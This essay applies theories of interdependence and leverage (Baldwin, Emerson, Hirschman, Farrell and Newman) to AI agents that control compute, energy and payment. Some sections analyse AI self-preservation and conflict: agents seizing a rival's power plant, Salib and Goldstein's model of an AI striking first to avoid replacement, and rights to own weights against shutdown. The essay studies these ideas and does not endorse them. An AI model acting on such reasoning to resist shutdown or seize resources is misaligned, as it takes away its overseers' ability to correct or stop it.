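# Weaponized interdependence and asymmetric dependence among AI agents

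## How dependence can restrain or coerce

Two parties are interdependent when each would be worse off if their relationship ended. Examples are two countries that trade heavily, or a factory and the customer that buys most of its output. The dependence is asymmetric when one side would lose much more than the other. Weaponized interdependence is the use of such ties to coerce. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the idea in 2019 for states that control the hubs of a network, the nodes through which a large share of its exchanges pass. Scholars developed these concepts for people, firms and states, but the concepts also apply to AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps, and trade or negotiate along the way) once some agents control what others need to run.

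Dependence can restrain a party or expose it to coercion. A party that depends heavily on its partner has a reason not to attack or bully it, an effect called restraint. The partner may notice this dependence and demand concessions in return for staying. Its ability to win them by threatening to end or limit the exchange is called leverage. The balance between restraint and leverage in a given relationship depends on what each party would lose, and for how long.

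### Dependence as the cost of breaking off

Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, reviewed about four centuries of usage and found two meanings of "dependence". The looser meaning is only that one thing varies with another, while the stricter is that a party relies on another for something that would be costly to do without. Writers on world affairs have long used the stricter meaning, and the Oxford English Dictionary has a seventeenth-century reference to depending on foreign countries for hemp. Baldwin uses it too, treating interdependence as a relation that would be costly for both sides to break. He means opportunity cost, the gap between what a party has now and the best it could get otherwise. The economist Albert Hirschman had already made this point about trade in 1945, noting that a stoppage would take away exactly what a country gains from trade.

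On this definition, a relationship can be very unpleasant and still count as interdependence. Baldwin argues that two states in an arms race are interdependent because either could stop racing, but each expects to be worse off if it does. The definition also makes the phrase "no alternative" inaccurate. A country that relies on imported oil could go without heating and close its factories, but it prefers to keep importing.

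Baldwin takes a classic illustration of restraint from Norman Angell, a British writer on war and trade before the First World War. Two men are in a leaky boat, far from shore in a heavy sea. One rows and the other bails, and if either stops, both drown. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he bails harder. The bailer answers that the rower would then drown too, and the threat fails. Angell concluded that force becomes less useful as interdependence grows. Baldwin calls this claim plausible and testable, but adds that it may be false.

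A small change to the story turns restraint into coercion. Suppose the rower has a life jacket and the shore is near. The two men still do the same work and both still gain from it, but now only the rower can survive without the other. He can therefore make a serious threat to leave unless the bailer works harder. The rower's exit option has improved. A party's exit option is the best it can do without its present partner, taking into account how long the switch takes.

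The sociologist Richard Emerson gave this a compact form. In Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, the dependence of one party on another rises with how much it wants what the other supplies and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Power is then the other party's dependence seen from the opposite side:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}, \qquad P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

The power of A over B, $P_{AB}$, is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and $D_{BA}$ is the dependence of B on A. Power is therefore a property of a relation, so when we call a party powerful, we need to specify over whom.

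An invented example shows how the same losses can create both leverage and restraint. Suppose B would lose 9 from a cutoff and A would lose only 1. A demands a concession that would leave B worse off by 5. If refusing risks the cutoff and conceding prevents it, B does better to concede when it puts the chance of a cutoff above five in nine. B has good reason to put the chance high, because A would lose so little. Now raise A's loss to 8. B would still lose 9, but A's threat is much harder to believe. A also has a new reason for caution, because any attack that would end the exchange must now gain A more than 8 to be worthwhile. B's dependence gives A leverage and A's own dependence restrains it, so a lopsided relationship restrains the weaker party much more than the stronger one.

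Emerson measures A's power advantage as the difference between the two sides' dependences, and the cohesion of the relation as their average. In the lopsided version of the example, the advantage is 8 and the cohesion is 5; in the nearly even version, the advantage is 1 and the cohesion is 8.5. Two equally balanced relations can differ greatly in cohesion. Even in a balanced relation, each side can exert a great deal of control over the other when both are highly dependent, which is why two partners who need each other badly may keep haggling over every term.

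None of these quantities is fixed. Emerson's own example of an exit option is an employee with other openings close by, who depends less on the present employer than one who would have to travel far for work. From his two variables he derives four ways in which an unequal relation can move towards balance:

1. The weaker party comes to want the thing less.
2. It cultivates other sources.
3. It gives the stronger party more reason to value the relation.
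4. It closes off the stronger party's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition with the others to whom that party could turn.

Emerson distinguishes all of these from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that compliance hurts less. This makes one demand easier to meet but leaves the party just as exposed to the next. He thinks unequal relations are unstable because they encourage the use of power, which in turn prompts the adjustments.

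### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The time that adjustment takes is the subject of a distinction that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made standard in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is the cost that a cutoff imposes before a party has adjusted. Vulnerability is the cost that remains after it has adjusted. (Baldwin points out that Kenneth Waltz had drawn much the same distinction in 1970.)

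Baldwin gives the example of two people, one who lives within easy walking distance of ten drugstores and one who has a single drugstore within fifty miles. If each finds their usual drugstore closed one morning, both are at first without their medicine, so their sensitivity is about equal. By noon the first person has walked to another drugstore. The second must drive more than fifty miles each way, that month and every month after, and this recurring burden is their vulnerability.

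A shopkeeper's leverage depends on the customer's alternatives. If the owner of one shop among ten doubles the price, the customer walks down the street. The owner of the only shop can raise the price until the customer would rather make the long drive to another, so the exit option limits what a threat can extract. A party that expects its losses to end soon can refuse a demand and wait, but one that expects them to continue has to weigh the demand against those continuing losses, so only vulnerability gives lasting leverage. Even that leverage shrinks if a second drugstore opens or the customer arranges delivery by post.

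The distinction can obscure how much sensitivity matters when a party cannot survive until it has finished adjusting. A diabetic who needs insulin tonight gets no help from a shop that will open next month. In such cases the short-run harm is decisive, and a supplier that makes a demand before the switch is complete can extract a great deal. An assessment of the exit option should therefore include how long the switch takes as well as what the substitute costs.

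High sensitivity can even be a sign of weak dependence. Baldwin quotes the economist Richard Cooper, who used "sensitivity" for the way transactions in one country respond to developments in another. Trade flows that react sharply to small price changes often do so because buyers can easily switch to domestic goods, and the easier the switch, the less the trade is worth to them. A large and visible reaction to a disruption is therefore poor evidence of leverage. Baldwin keeps the distinction between sensitivity and dependence, but would call this kind of responsiveness "mutual sensitivity" instead of "interdependence".

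He also cautions that anyone inferring power from trade figures should specify who depends on whom, and for what. The United States of 1980 might have depended on Saudi Arabia for oil but not at all in arms-control talks. There is also no political equivalent of money for adding up such dependences, so the single "unit" in the numerical example above is a convenience. If one party needs the other's oil and the other needs its food, whether their dependence is balanced depends on how each of them values the two.

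Dependence also gives the stronger party only potential power. That party may not want to use it, and the weaker party may hold out longer because it cares more about the dispute. The stronger party can also have influence without trying to use it. Baldwin imagines Japan, reliant on Saudi oil, softening its position on the Arab-Israeli dispute before any Saudi official asks it to. An observer who counted threats would find none and might conclude that Saudi Arabia had no influence. Anyone who searches AI agents' message logs for explicit threats could make the same mistake.

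### The agents and the inputs

In this debate, "AI agent" refers to two very different things, and arguments often switch between them. The agents that trade and negotiate in 2026 act on behalf of a person, firm or state, called the principal. When a purchasing agent bargains with a supplier's agent, the firms own the money and the goods, and they bear the loss if the deal fails. The exit option also belongs to the buying firm, which can switch to another supplier, run a different agent, or hand the negotiation to an employee. An agent of this kind has little of its own to lose, however hard it bargains.

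The other case is hypothetical. Future agents might have effective control over their own data centres, power supplies or funds, with no principal directing how they use them. The agent itself would then be the dependent party, and if it lost its computing supply, there might be no owner with an interest in restoring it. Researchers can observe how present agents behave when a counterpart depends on them, but they can only reason about these future agents from theory and from the record of states and firms. Experiments on present agents are weak evidence about future ones, because present agents follow a principal's instructions and have no stake in their own supply.

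Compute, energy and payment are the inputs that matter here because an agent cannot run without the first two or trade without the third. Compute means the chips and data centres on which AI systems are trained and run, and the chips need a continuous supply of electricity. Losing access to payment affects an agent less immediately. If its hardware is already paid for, the agent keeps running after its account closes, but it can no longer buy anything, including the next month of compute.

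In Emerson's account, an agent's dependence on a supplier rises with how much it wants what the supplier provides and falls with how available the same thing is elsewhere. AI agents have a strong want for inputs such as compute, whatever their goals. Baldwin remarks that cornering the market in brussels sprouts would be a poor way to make others dependent, since most people would eat something else. An AI agent, by contrast, can do little to reduce its need for compute beyond running a smaller model or working more slowly. Most of the variation in dependence must therefore come from whether the agent can get the same inputs elsewhere.

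The three inputs also differ in how much time they leave for adjustment. Unused chip time cannot be saved for later. Batteries and generators can cover a power interruption for a limited period. Money keeps for years, provided that whoever holds the account continues to honour it. But a software agent has an option that an oil importer lacks. If a saved copy of the agent survives, it can resume on other machines, so a cutoff need not be permanent. This requires another provider with spare machines that is willing to host the copy. Without one, the agent remains dependent on its current provider, whereas several competing hosts would leave it much less dependent on any one of them.

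### The question and the four views

If AI agents come to control compute, energy or payment systems that other agents rely on, their dependence on one another could discourage conflict, as it does for the two men in the boat, or it could give some of them a lasting means of coercion. Firms whose agents trade with each other already face this question, though the stakes are mostly commercial. The stakes would be higher for agents that held these resources for themselves, because a cutoff could stop the other party from functioning at all.

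There are four views on whether and how dependence can restrain or coerce. The first is that mutual dependence restrains, because parties who would both lose heavily from a rupture avoid provoking it. Second, Hirschman argues that unequal dependence gives power to whichever party could more easily do without the exchange. Third, Farrell and Newman argue that network hubs give power, so a party's position in the whole network matters more than its balance of dependence with any single partner. The fourth view is that economic leverage is weak or wears out, since targets often refuse to comply and then find substitutes.

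The views are partly compatible. Restraint and Hirschman's kind of power both follow from the equations above, with different numbers put in. They part on five points:

1. Whether compute, energy and finance will run through hubs. If agents can buy each of them from many sellers, the hub argument has little to work on.
2. Whether the agent, its owner or a state would control a hub. An agent that operates a data centre which its owner can switch off has no independent leverage to use.
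3. Whether present AI agents exploit dependence when they have the chance. This is the only one of the five that researchers can test directly on AI systems now.
4. Whether coerced parties comply, find substitutes or fight. Compliance would favour the two views on which dependence gives power, and substitution the view that leverage wears out. Fighting would count against restraint as well.
5. Whether a hub holder, meaning whoever can in fact open, close or watch a hub, can bind itself not to abuse the position. If it can, others may rely on the hub without much fear; if it cannot, they have reason to pay for an exit option before they need one.

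## The view that mutual dependence restrains conflict

Montesquieu and Kant both held that commerce makes for peace, and the usual modern defence of the claim is a calculation of opportunity cost. An attack ends the exchange between two parties, so the attacker gives up its future trade as well as paying for the fight. It does better to refrain when

$$G < T + C$$

where $G$ is what it expects to gain by attacking, $T$ is the value of the trade it would lose, and $C$ is the cost of fighting. Most of $T$ lies in the future. If trade brings a party $t$ each month, and $\delta$ is the chance each month that the trade lasts into the next, then

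$$T = \frac{t}{1-\delta}$$

In a hypothetical case, agent A runs a data centre, agent B runs the power plant that supplies it, and neither has a principal above it. A could try to take over the plant by breaking into B's control system. Control of the plant would be worth 100 to A, and the attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, so $G$ is 60. A would lose 15 by trying, whether or not it succeeded. Buying B's electricity leaves A better off by 2 a month than its next best source would, and A thinks the arrangement has a 96 per cent chance of lasting from one month to the next, so $T$ is 50. A leaves the plant alone because 60 is less than 65, the sum of $T$ and the 15 lost by trying. If A's confidence slips to 95 per cent, $T$ falls to 40 and the attack becomes worthwhile, although nothing about this month's trade has changed.

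The same calculation applies to B. Suppose B gains 1 a month from selling to A and shares A's original confidence, so its $T$ is 25. Seizing the data centre would bring it an expected 32, also at a cost of 15. Since 32 is less than 25 + 15 = 40, B refrains too. Peace requires the inequality to hold for both agents, because a large $T$ for one does not restrain the other.

### Whether a rival would just demand more

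Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, accept that states with economic ties fight less, but largely reject mutual dependence as the explanation. They object that a rival who knows a state has trade to lose can demand more from it.

In their example, two states dispute 100 dollars, and a war would give each an even chance of taking all of it. War would cost A 20 dollars and B between 0 and 40, an amount only B knows. A makes a single offer of 30 dollars, which B accepts if its war costs are 20 or more and otherwise fights. If war would also destroy trade worth 10 dollars to each side, A cuts its offer to 20, because 20 plus the trade is worth as much to B as 30 was before. B fights in the same cases as before, and A keeps 10 dollars more of the disputed money when B accepts.

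This result depends on A cutting its offer by the full value of the trade, and A would be unwise to do so. A now has 10 dollars of its own to lose if B refuses, which is a reason to be less greedy. If every war cost for B between 0 and 40 is equally likely, the offers that give A its highest expected payoff are these:

| Who would lose 10 dollars of trade in a war | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
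|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 dollars | 25% |
| Only B | 35 dollars | 12.5% |
| Only A | 45 dollars | 12.5% |
| Both | 40 dollars | none |

So the opportunity-cost argument holds in this game, where one side makes a single offer. When both sides would lose the trade, war is less likely, and A does not get better terms as a result. When only B would lose it, war is still less likely than with no trade at all, but B gets a worse settlement. Gartzke and colleagues state their general result for symmetric bargains, however, and it may well hold under other bargaining rules.

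They do allow one exception. If war would cost B between 50 and 90 dollars, B can never expect to gain by fighting and would accept any offer. They think trade is rarely valuable enough to have this effect except in minor disputes. An agent that could not run without its partner's compute might be in this position in almost any dispute. It would not fight, but this is not the peace that defenders of commerce had in mind, because the agent would have to concede whatever its partner asked.

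### Showing resolve without fighting

Gartzke and colleagues replace opportunity cost with a different mechanism. In their account, wars happen because a state that badly wants to avoid fighting has an incentive to claim that it is willing to fight. A state can easily make this claim whether or not it is true, so the other side cannot tell when it is bluffing and sometimes offers too little to an opponent that will fight.

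Trade gives B a way to show, without fighting, that it is ready to fight. Suppose B can cut off trade before A makes its offer. If B is ready to fight, it expects to lose the trade anyway, so it loses little by cutting it off early. If B is bluffing, it would rather keep the trade and accept a poor settlement. When B cuts off trade, A therefore infers that B is ready to fight and makes a better offer.

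Cutting a tie to show resolve should also hurt the other party. Gartzke and colleagues compare a party that hurts only itself to a man who proves his resolve by severing his own limb, then has to bargain with an opponent who still has all of his. He would do better to sever the opponent's. The benefits of the tie therefore have to be "jointly contingent", meaning that each side's share depends on the tie surviving. This is a problem for the more dependent party. If B needs A's compute but A would barely miss B's business, B can prove its resolve only by badly harming itself.

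Gartzke and colleagues' historical cases show how close signalling is to coercion. In 1911 France sent troops to Fez in Morocco, Germany demanded compensation, and talks broke down in July. France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks. By September Germany had a financial crisis that threatened its currency, and in November it conceded. In 1956, after Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States sold pounds and threatened to block British access to the International Monetary Fund's reserves. Britain ordered a ceasefire the day after the selling started. Gartzke and colleagues argue that financial ties let one side demonstrate resolve without using its own army. But Germany and Britain may have given way because of the economic damage, regardless of what they had learned about their opponents' resolve. Gartzke and colleagues also concede that it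 is questionable whether the United States would have intervened militarily at Suez. If it would not have, its financial pressure was not a substitute for force.

An AI agent could send the same kind of signal by suspending a profitable contract for a day. With 2026 agents, the principal would bear the loss, so the suspension would be informative only if the other side believed the principal had approved it. If the agent could freely lose its principal's money, the suspension would reveal very little about how far the principal was prepared to go.

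### Entanglement and networks with several hubs

Nye (2016) uses "entanglement" for interdependence that means a successful cyberattack seriously harms the attacker as well as the victim. This can deter attacks without retaliation. An agent that brings down a payment network loses its own access to payments even if no one identifies it as the attacker. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, therefore lists entanglement among the forms of deterrence that still work when the source of an attack is hard to identify. This matters for software agents, which could be hard to identify because they could act through many accounts and copies.

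Entanglement restrains only attackers that are themselves entangled. Nye expects major states such as China to be more entangled than many non-state groups. Chicago Policy Review's *Creating Safe Cyberspace* gives North Korea as a case where entanglement offers little protection, because the country has weak ties to the world economy. Entanglement also does little to prevent a precise attack. An agent that quietly diverts only a rival's share of a data centre damages nothing that it uses itself.

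Dependence might also become more even with time. Keohane and Nye argued that global networks have several hubs and that other participants come to connect with each other directly. In *US is Not the World's Hub*, Nye (2002) argued against picturing the world economy as an American hub with spokes. Europe and Japan were alternative centres for trade, and London, Frankfurt and Tokyo mattered for capital flows as well as New York. The hub was also vulnerable, as the United States had learned when the financial crises of 1997 spread through global markets. Central players gain most when the others cannot easily reach each other, and cheap internet connections were making it easier for them to do so.

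Nye supported the last point with a projection that by 2003 there would be 60 million more internet users abroad than in the United States. But one can infer little from the number of users about who runs the exchanges and servers that carry all their traffic. Farrell and Newman answer that key economic networks have become more centralised. If Keohane and Nye are right about the networks that AI agents come to use, an agent with a single supplier of compute today could expect more suppliers later, and a lopsided relation might come to restrain both sides.

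### Trade as a way out of conflict between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the most developed application of this view to AI. They consider a future system of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with its makers' and which could win or lose a fight with them. They exclude today's systems as too weak, since people can turn them off. Under existing law, a company would own the future AI and would want to replace it with one that served the company better. The AI would foresee this and have reason to strike first.

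They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does, so both attack and each ends up with a third of what it would have had under peace.

A treaty would not help, because the courts meant to enforce it might not survive a breach. They argue that a bare right not to be shut down would not help either. Such a right transfers value from humans to AIs, so humans always have a reason to withdraw it. It is also fragile. If a lone attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could prevent conflict, because the AIs would need at least 1,000 to submit and the humans would need at least 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, a total of 4,000.

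Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to own property, sue for damage and, most importantly, make enforceable contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for compute to use as it likes. Without a court, each deal is a small prisoner's dilemma. Honest exchange gives both sides 3, but a party that takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets 5. Damages cut the cheater's payoff to 2, so both sides keep the deal. A successful attack yields 5,000 but ends the game, while parties that keep trading each earn more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades.

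The number of trades has to be open-ended. If both sides knew which trade was the last, each would attack then instead of trading, which would give each a reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades, but that is true only if the parties are very patient. If each trade is worth $\delta$ times the one before, even an endless series is worth only $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $\delta$ is above 0.9994. Below that figure, no number of trades is enough. If the parties trade once a day and discount the future only because the trade might end, they must expect it to last about four and a half years. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, so the exact threshold means little, but with enough impatience or distrust, continued trade is always worth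 less than a single large gain.

Contracts also leave mutual attack as a possible outcome. A side that expects to be attacked still gets more from attacking (1,000) than from trading (0). Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both sides do best under peace, but each will choose it only if it trusts the other to do the same. The more the trade is worth, the less trust this takes. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to one in six.

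*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes much the same structure. Humans choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. When the AI's net incentive to confront is zero or more, the only equilibrium is conflict. When it is negative, there is also a peaceful equilibrium, and which one the parties reach depends partly on what the humans believe the AI's incentive to be. In the terms used above, satisfying the inequality makes peace possible, but the other side must also know that it is satisfied.

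### Contracts among AI agents

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, reasoning that identical copies might act as one. Several agents with different goals could face the same dilemma with each other. Trade between them might be more durable than trade with people in one respect, because trade with people fails if they run out of things to offer. Salib and Goldstein hope comparative advantage will prevent this, since an AI that is better at everything may still gain by leaving some work to humans and spending its own time on what it does best. But an agent that runs power plants and one that runs data centres have something to sell each other regardless of what human labour is worth.

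*Against Coercion* (2026) extends the contract idea to relations among AIs. It proposes that each AI should have an inalienable legal right to own its weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) and the compute it needs to exist. It claims that AIs would value this right as protection from each other as well as from humans, and that secure survival would stop any one of them from trying to dominate the rest.

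That inference is optimistic, because a right to compute protects an agent from a stronger one only if somebody can enforce it, and an agent strong enough to dominate the others might be strong enough to ignore the court. Unlike trade, the proposal would reduce coercion by making agents less dependent on each other, which would also weaken a restraint on conflict. An agent that securely owns all the compute it needs has less to fear from a cutoff, but it also has less to lose by falling out with other agents.

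Critics' more immediate worry is that AI rights would outlaw the off-switch people might need against a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that a shutdown procedure could be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights as if they were treated as objects, provided that the law balances competing rights and follows due process. If so, humans could keep the means to stop an agent that attacked another. But in Salib and Goldstein's model, shutdown counts as an attack. An agent that thinks it will probably be shut down, even lawfully, expects less future trade, so the off-switch works as a safeguard only if agents believe that good behaviour will keep them running.

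### What the view needs

Dependence restrains both parties only if each would lose from a break. Asymmetry weakens this condition most directly. In the bargaining example, trade prevented half as much fighting when only one side would lose from a break as when both would, and the dependent side got worse terms.

Both sides must also expect the trade to continue. In the power-plant example, a difference of one percentage point in confidence decided the outcome. Lopsided relations can last for decades, but the asymmetry can also start a decline. A dependent agent that fears a cutoff has reason to build its own supply, and when its partner notices this, the partner also expects less future trade.

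Mutual dependence also restrains conflict only if neither side can take by force what it now buys. Salib and Goldstein make the related point that trade in resources gives AIs a reason for peace only until the resources have changed hands, whereas a continuing need for human labour could preserve that reason for much longer. Much of what AI agents would trade is closer to resources than to labour. A captured data centre or power plant may keep running for its captor, unless its operation needs the previous holder's cooperation. This condition depends on asymmetry of force, which need not match asymmetry of trade. An agent that relies heavily on a weaker neighbour for power has a motive to seize the neighbour's plant, because capturing it would permanently end the danger of a cutoff.

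## Hirschman's view that unequal dependence gives power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Hirschman starts from the same opportunity cost as the argument for peace. He adds that any government can stop its country's trade, so one that would lose little by doing so can threaten a partner that would lose a lot. Nazi Germany had drawn the small countries of south-eastern Europe into its trade during the 1930s, and Hirschman wanted to explain how ordinary buying and selling could produce that kind of power.

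### The supply effect and the influence effect

Hirschman argued that trade adds to a state's power in two ways. The supply effect is the strength it gains from the goods that trade brings in, such as oil for its tanks. The influence effect is the power it gains because others would suffer if it stopped trading. The supply effect matters mainly in war or when war threatens, but the influence effect works without an army, and Hirschman expected it to persist even if countries abolished war.

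An AI agent that runs a data centre benefits from the supply effect when it buys cheap electricity, because it can then run more chips. The agent has influence over the power plant if the plant would struggle to find another customer.

A state that wants the supply effect guards against being cut off by building up stocks and buying from neighbours and friends. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a commentary on interest.co.nz, sees the same policy today in efforts to stockpile rare earths, make semiconductors at home and move trade towards friendly countries. A state that wants influence tries to make a stoppage of trade painful for its partner but tolerable for itself. The two aims can conflict, because a state that comes to need its partner's goods gives that partner some influence in return.

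### What determines the size of the influence effect

Hirschman names three things that determine how much influence country A gains in country B by trading with it. One is B's total gain from the trade. The volume of trade is a poor guide to that gain, because B may gain more from a small quantity of a component its factories cannot do without than from a large quantity of goods it could make itself almost as cheaply.

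A's influence also depends on how long and how painful B's adjustment would be if A stopped trading. B may eventually find other uses for its workers and land, but in the meantime its farmers cannot sell their crops and its factories stand idle. Adjustment is hardest where people and equipment cannot easily move to other work, or where a whole region produces one thing for one foreign market. Two countries that gain equally from trade can therefore differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to losing it.

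The last factor is the strength of the interests that the trade creates inside B. Exporters who sell to A, and the regions that depend on those exports, will press their own government to stay on good terms with A. They will do so even when the country as a whole could adjust fairly cheaply, because the losses would fall on them. A does not have to threaten anyone. B's national losses are therefore an incomplete measure of A's influence, since a small group with good access to ministers may have more influence on policy than many consumers who would each lose a little.

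### How a state makes others dependent

Hirschman uses these factors to work out what a government seeking influence would do. It would direct its trade towards small countries, because trade that is minor for a large economy can be most of a small one's. It would buy goods that few others want, or pay above the world price, so that the sellers could not find an equally good market elsewhere. It would sell specialised goods that shape how the partner produces and consumes. For example, a factory built around one country's machines needs that country's spare parts. It would also settle trade bilaterally, so that the partner could spend its export earnings only in the government's own country. Finally, it would discourage the partner from building industries that could replace imports.

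Several of these policies make the partner better off, at least at first. A country that receives a high price for its wheat gains more from the trade, so it has more to lose. Hirschman accepts that a state can buy influence with generous prices, but he denies that it has to, because trade at ordinary prices also gives the partner something to lose.

A small country's natural defence is to spread its trade over many partners, though this usually means turning down some of the best offers. To measure how far countries had done so, Hirschman devised an index of concentration. If $x_i$ is a country's trade with partner $i$ and $X$ is its total trade, then

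$$C = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(100\,\frac{x_i}{X}\right)^2}$$

The index is 100 when all trade goes to one partner. With ten equal partners, it is about 32. If one partner takes 59 per cent and ten others share the rest equally, it is about 60, so the one large partner almost entirely determines the result. Competition authorities now measure how far a few firms dominate a market with a similar measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which leaves out the square root.

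A high value of $C$ for B shows that B depends on few partners, but not whether they depend on B. Hirschman therefore also calculated how much the large trading nations had favoured trade with small countries.

### Germany and south-eastern Europe

Hirschman's figures for Bulgaria in 1938 show how unequal such a relation could become:

| Trade flow | Share of Bulgaria's total | Share of Germany's total |
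|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian goods sold to Germany | 59% of exports | 1.5% of imports |
| German goods sold to Bulgaria | 52% of imports | 1.1% of exports |

Each row describes a single flow of goods from both countries' sides. If the trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for most of its exports while other countries were restricting imports. Germany would have had to replace only 1.5 per cent of its imports.

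German policy in the region followed much of Hirschman's list. Germany often paid more than world prices for farm products. Under its clearing agreements, it credited the payments to accounts in marks that the seller's country could spend only on German goods. German firms also encouraged farmers in Romania and Bulgaria to grow soya beans, for which Germany was the obvious customer. The trade also served the supply effect, because food and raw materials from the Balkans came overland, where a naval blockade could not stop them.

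The figures show that Germany could influence these countries, but they are weaker evidence that trade decided what the countries did. Bulgaria joined the Axis in March 1941, but by then German troops were waiting in Romania to cross its border. Yugoslavia, which also traded heavily with Germany, joined later that month. Its economic dependence did not stop officers from overthrowing the government within two days, and Germany resorted to force, invading in April.

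### A cutoff between two agents

Hirschman wrote about states, but Emerson's rule that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A applies to any two parties, including two AI agents. Suppose an energy agent and a compute agent have no principals and trade with each other, each gaining 10 a month. If the trade stopped, the energy agent could replace 80 per cent of its gain after one month, because other data centres sell computing time. The compute agent could replace only 20 per cent after twelve months, because it would have to wait for a new grid connection.

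A simple measure of dependence counts only the part of the gain that an agent cannot replace, over the months that the switch takes:

$$\text{energy agent: } 10 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 2$$

$$\text{compute agent: } 10 \times 0.8 \times 12 = 96$$

On this measure, the compute agent is 48 times as dependent as the energy agent, although both gain the same amount from the trade. By Emerson's rule, the energy agent has nearly all the power.

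The measure correctly identifies the more dependent agent, but it doesn't capture all of their losses. An agent loses its whole gain until it has switched, and after that it keeps losing the part it cannot replace. Over the first year, the energy agent would lose 10 in the first month and 2 in each of the other eleven, a total of 32. The compute agent would lose 10 every month, a total of 120, so the ratio of their losses is below four to one. The compute agent is still much more exposed, but the energy agent would lose more by carrying out its threat than the simple measure suggests.

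The measure also leaves out whether the compute agent could keep running for twelve months without its usual power. If it could not, it might lose everything it has. The measure also relies on other suppliers still being willing to deal with an agent that has been cut off.

### Measuring the power of trade between countries

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, turn Hirschman's argument into a formal model and test it on about twenty years of international trade. In the model, countries first place their import orders. A dispute may then arise between two of them, when it is too late to switch suppliers. Either government can pay a fixed cost to open negotiations and threaten to withhold its exports in one sector, and the other can respond with its own threat.

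The two sides settle by Nash bargaining, a standard rule under which both gain the same amount compared with having no agreement. The side that would lose less without an agreement therefore receives a concession worth half the difference between the two losses. For the energy and compute agents, the concession is (120 − 32)/2 = 44 over the first year. The simple measure would have given 47. The choice of measure greatly changed the ratio of the agents' losses but hardly changed the difference between them, which determines the concession.

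No sanctions occur in this model because both sides prefer to settle. If the model is even roughly right, a record of cutoffs would miss most of the power that trade gives.

Each country's loss depends on how much it buys from the other and how easily it could buy elsewhere. If a share $s$ of a country's spending goes on a good from one supplier, losing access costs it roughly $s/\theta$, where $\theta$, the trade elasticity, measures how readily buyers switch between supplying countries when prices change. Losing a good that takes 10 per cent of spending would cost 5 per cent if $\theta$ is 2, but 1 per cent if $\theta$ is 10.

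Liu and Yang use this to construct a measure of the power of country $i$ over country $n$:

$$\text{Power}_{i \to n} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\theta_k}\left(\frac{V_{ni}^k}{V_n} - \frac{V_{in}^k}{V_i}\right)$$

$V_{ni}^k$ is the value of goods in sector $k$ that $n$ imports from $i$, and $V_n$ is the value of all $n$'s imports. The second fraction is the equivalent for $i$'s imports from $n$. Suppose each country gets 20 per cent of its imports from the other, but $n$ buys machinery with an elasticity of 2 and $i$ buys clothing with an elasticity of 10. The power of $i$ over $n$ is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, even though the import shares are equal. Similarly, Taiwan has a good deal of power over many countries because it dominates semiconductors, which are hard to replace, even though its total exports are modest beside those of the largest economies.

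The measure captures Hirschman's gain from trade and, through the elasticity, part of his adjustment cost, but it covers his argument about exports less well. In the basic model, a country that withholds its goods loses nothing and a ban on imports does not hurt the seller, so all the leverage comes from being a supplier, whereas much of Germany's influence in the 1930s came from being a buyer. Liu and Yang show that when producers have to invest in advance, an exporter's loss is still small as long as the importer takes only a small share of its output. A country that sells 59 per cent of its exports to one customer is far from meeting that condition. They acknowledge that the conclusion may also fail where sellers earn a profit on each sale, and construct alternative measures from export dependence.

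The approximation is also inaccurate for a party with one main supplier. If $\theta$ is 2 and one country supplies 90 per cent of some good, the model's exact formula gives a loss more than five times as large as the approximation. Few countries rely this heavily on one supplier for a broad category of goods, and Liu and Yang point out that imports are a small part of spending in most sectors. An AI agent that gets nearly all its compute from one provider would rely on it this heavily, so import-share measures designed for countries would understate the agent's dependence.

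### What happens when dependence becomes more unequal

To test whether power changes how countries behave, Liu and Yang use a database of political events that software extracted from newspapers around the world. They count non-violent dealings between each pair of countries from 2001 to 2021, such as ministerial talks, requests for meetings and appeals for economic cooperation. They then compare each pair with itself over time, controlling for worldwide trends, the difference in the two countries' GDP and the total trade between them.

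When the power asymmetry between two countries rises by one standard deviation, their dealings increase the next year by 38.4 per cent on average, or 18.8 per cent at the median. The increase appears in almost every category of event, and sanctions do not account for it.

Closer diplomatic relations could have changed the pattern of trade, so Liu and Yang predict each country's power over a partner from what the partner was importing before 2000 and how the country's exports to everyone else later grew. Neither depends on what the two governments were discussing in a given year, and the predicted increases in power also lead to more dealings between them. The effect is larger in sectors where buyers find it hard to switch suppliers, as Hirschman's argument implies. An explanation based only on the amount of trade would not predict this difference. The sectors with the strongest effects include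 chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment, and optical and medical instruments.

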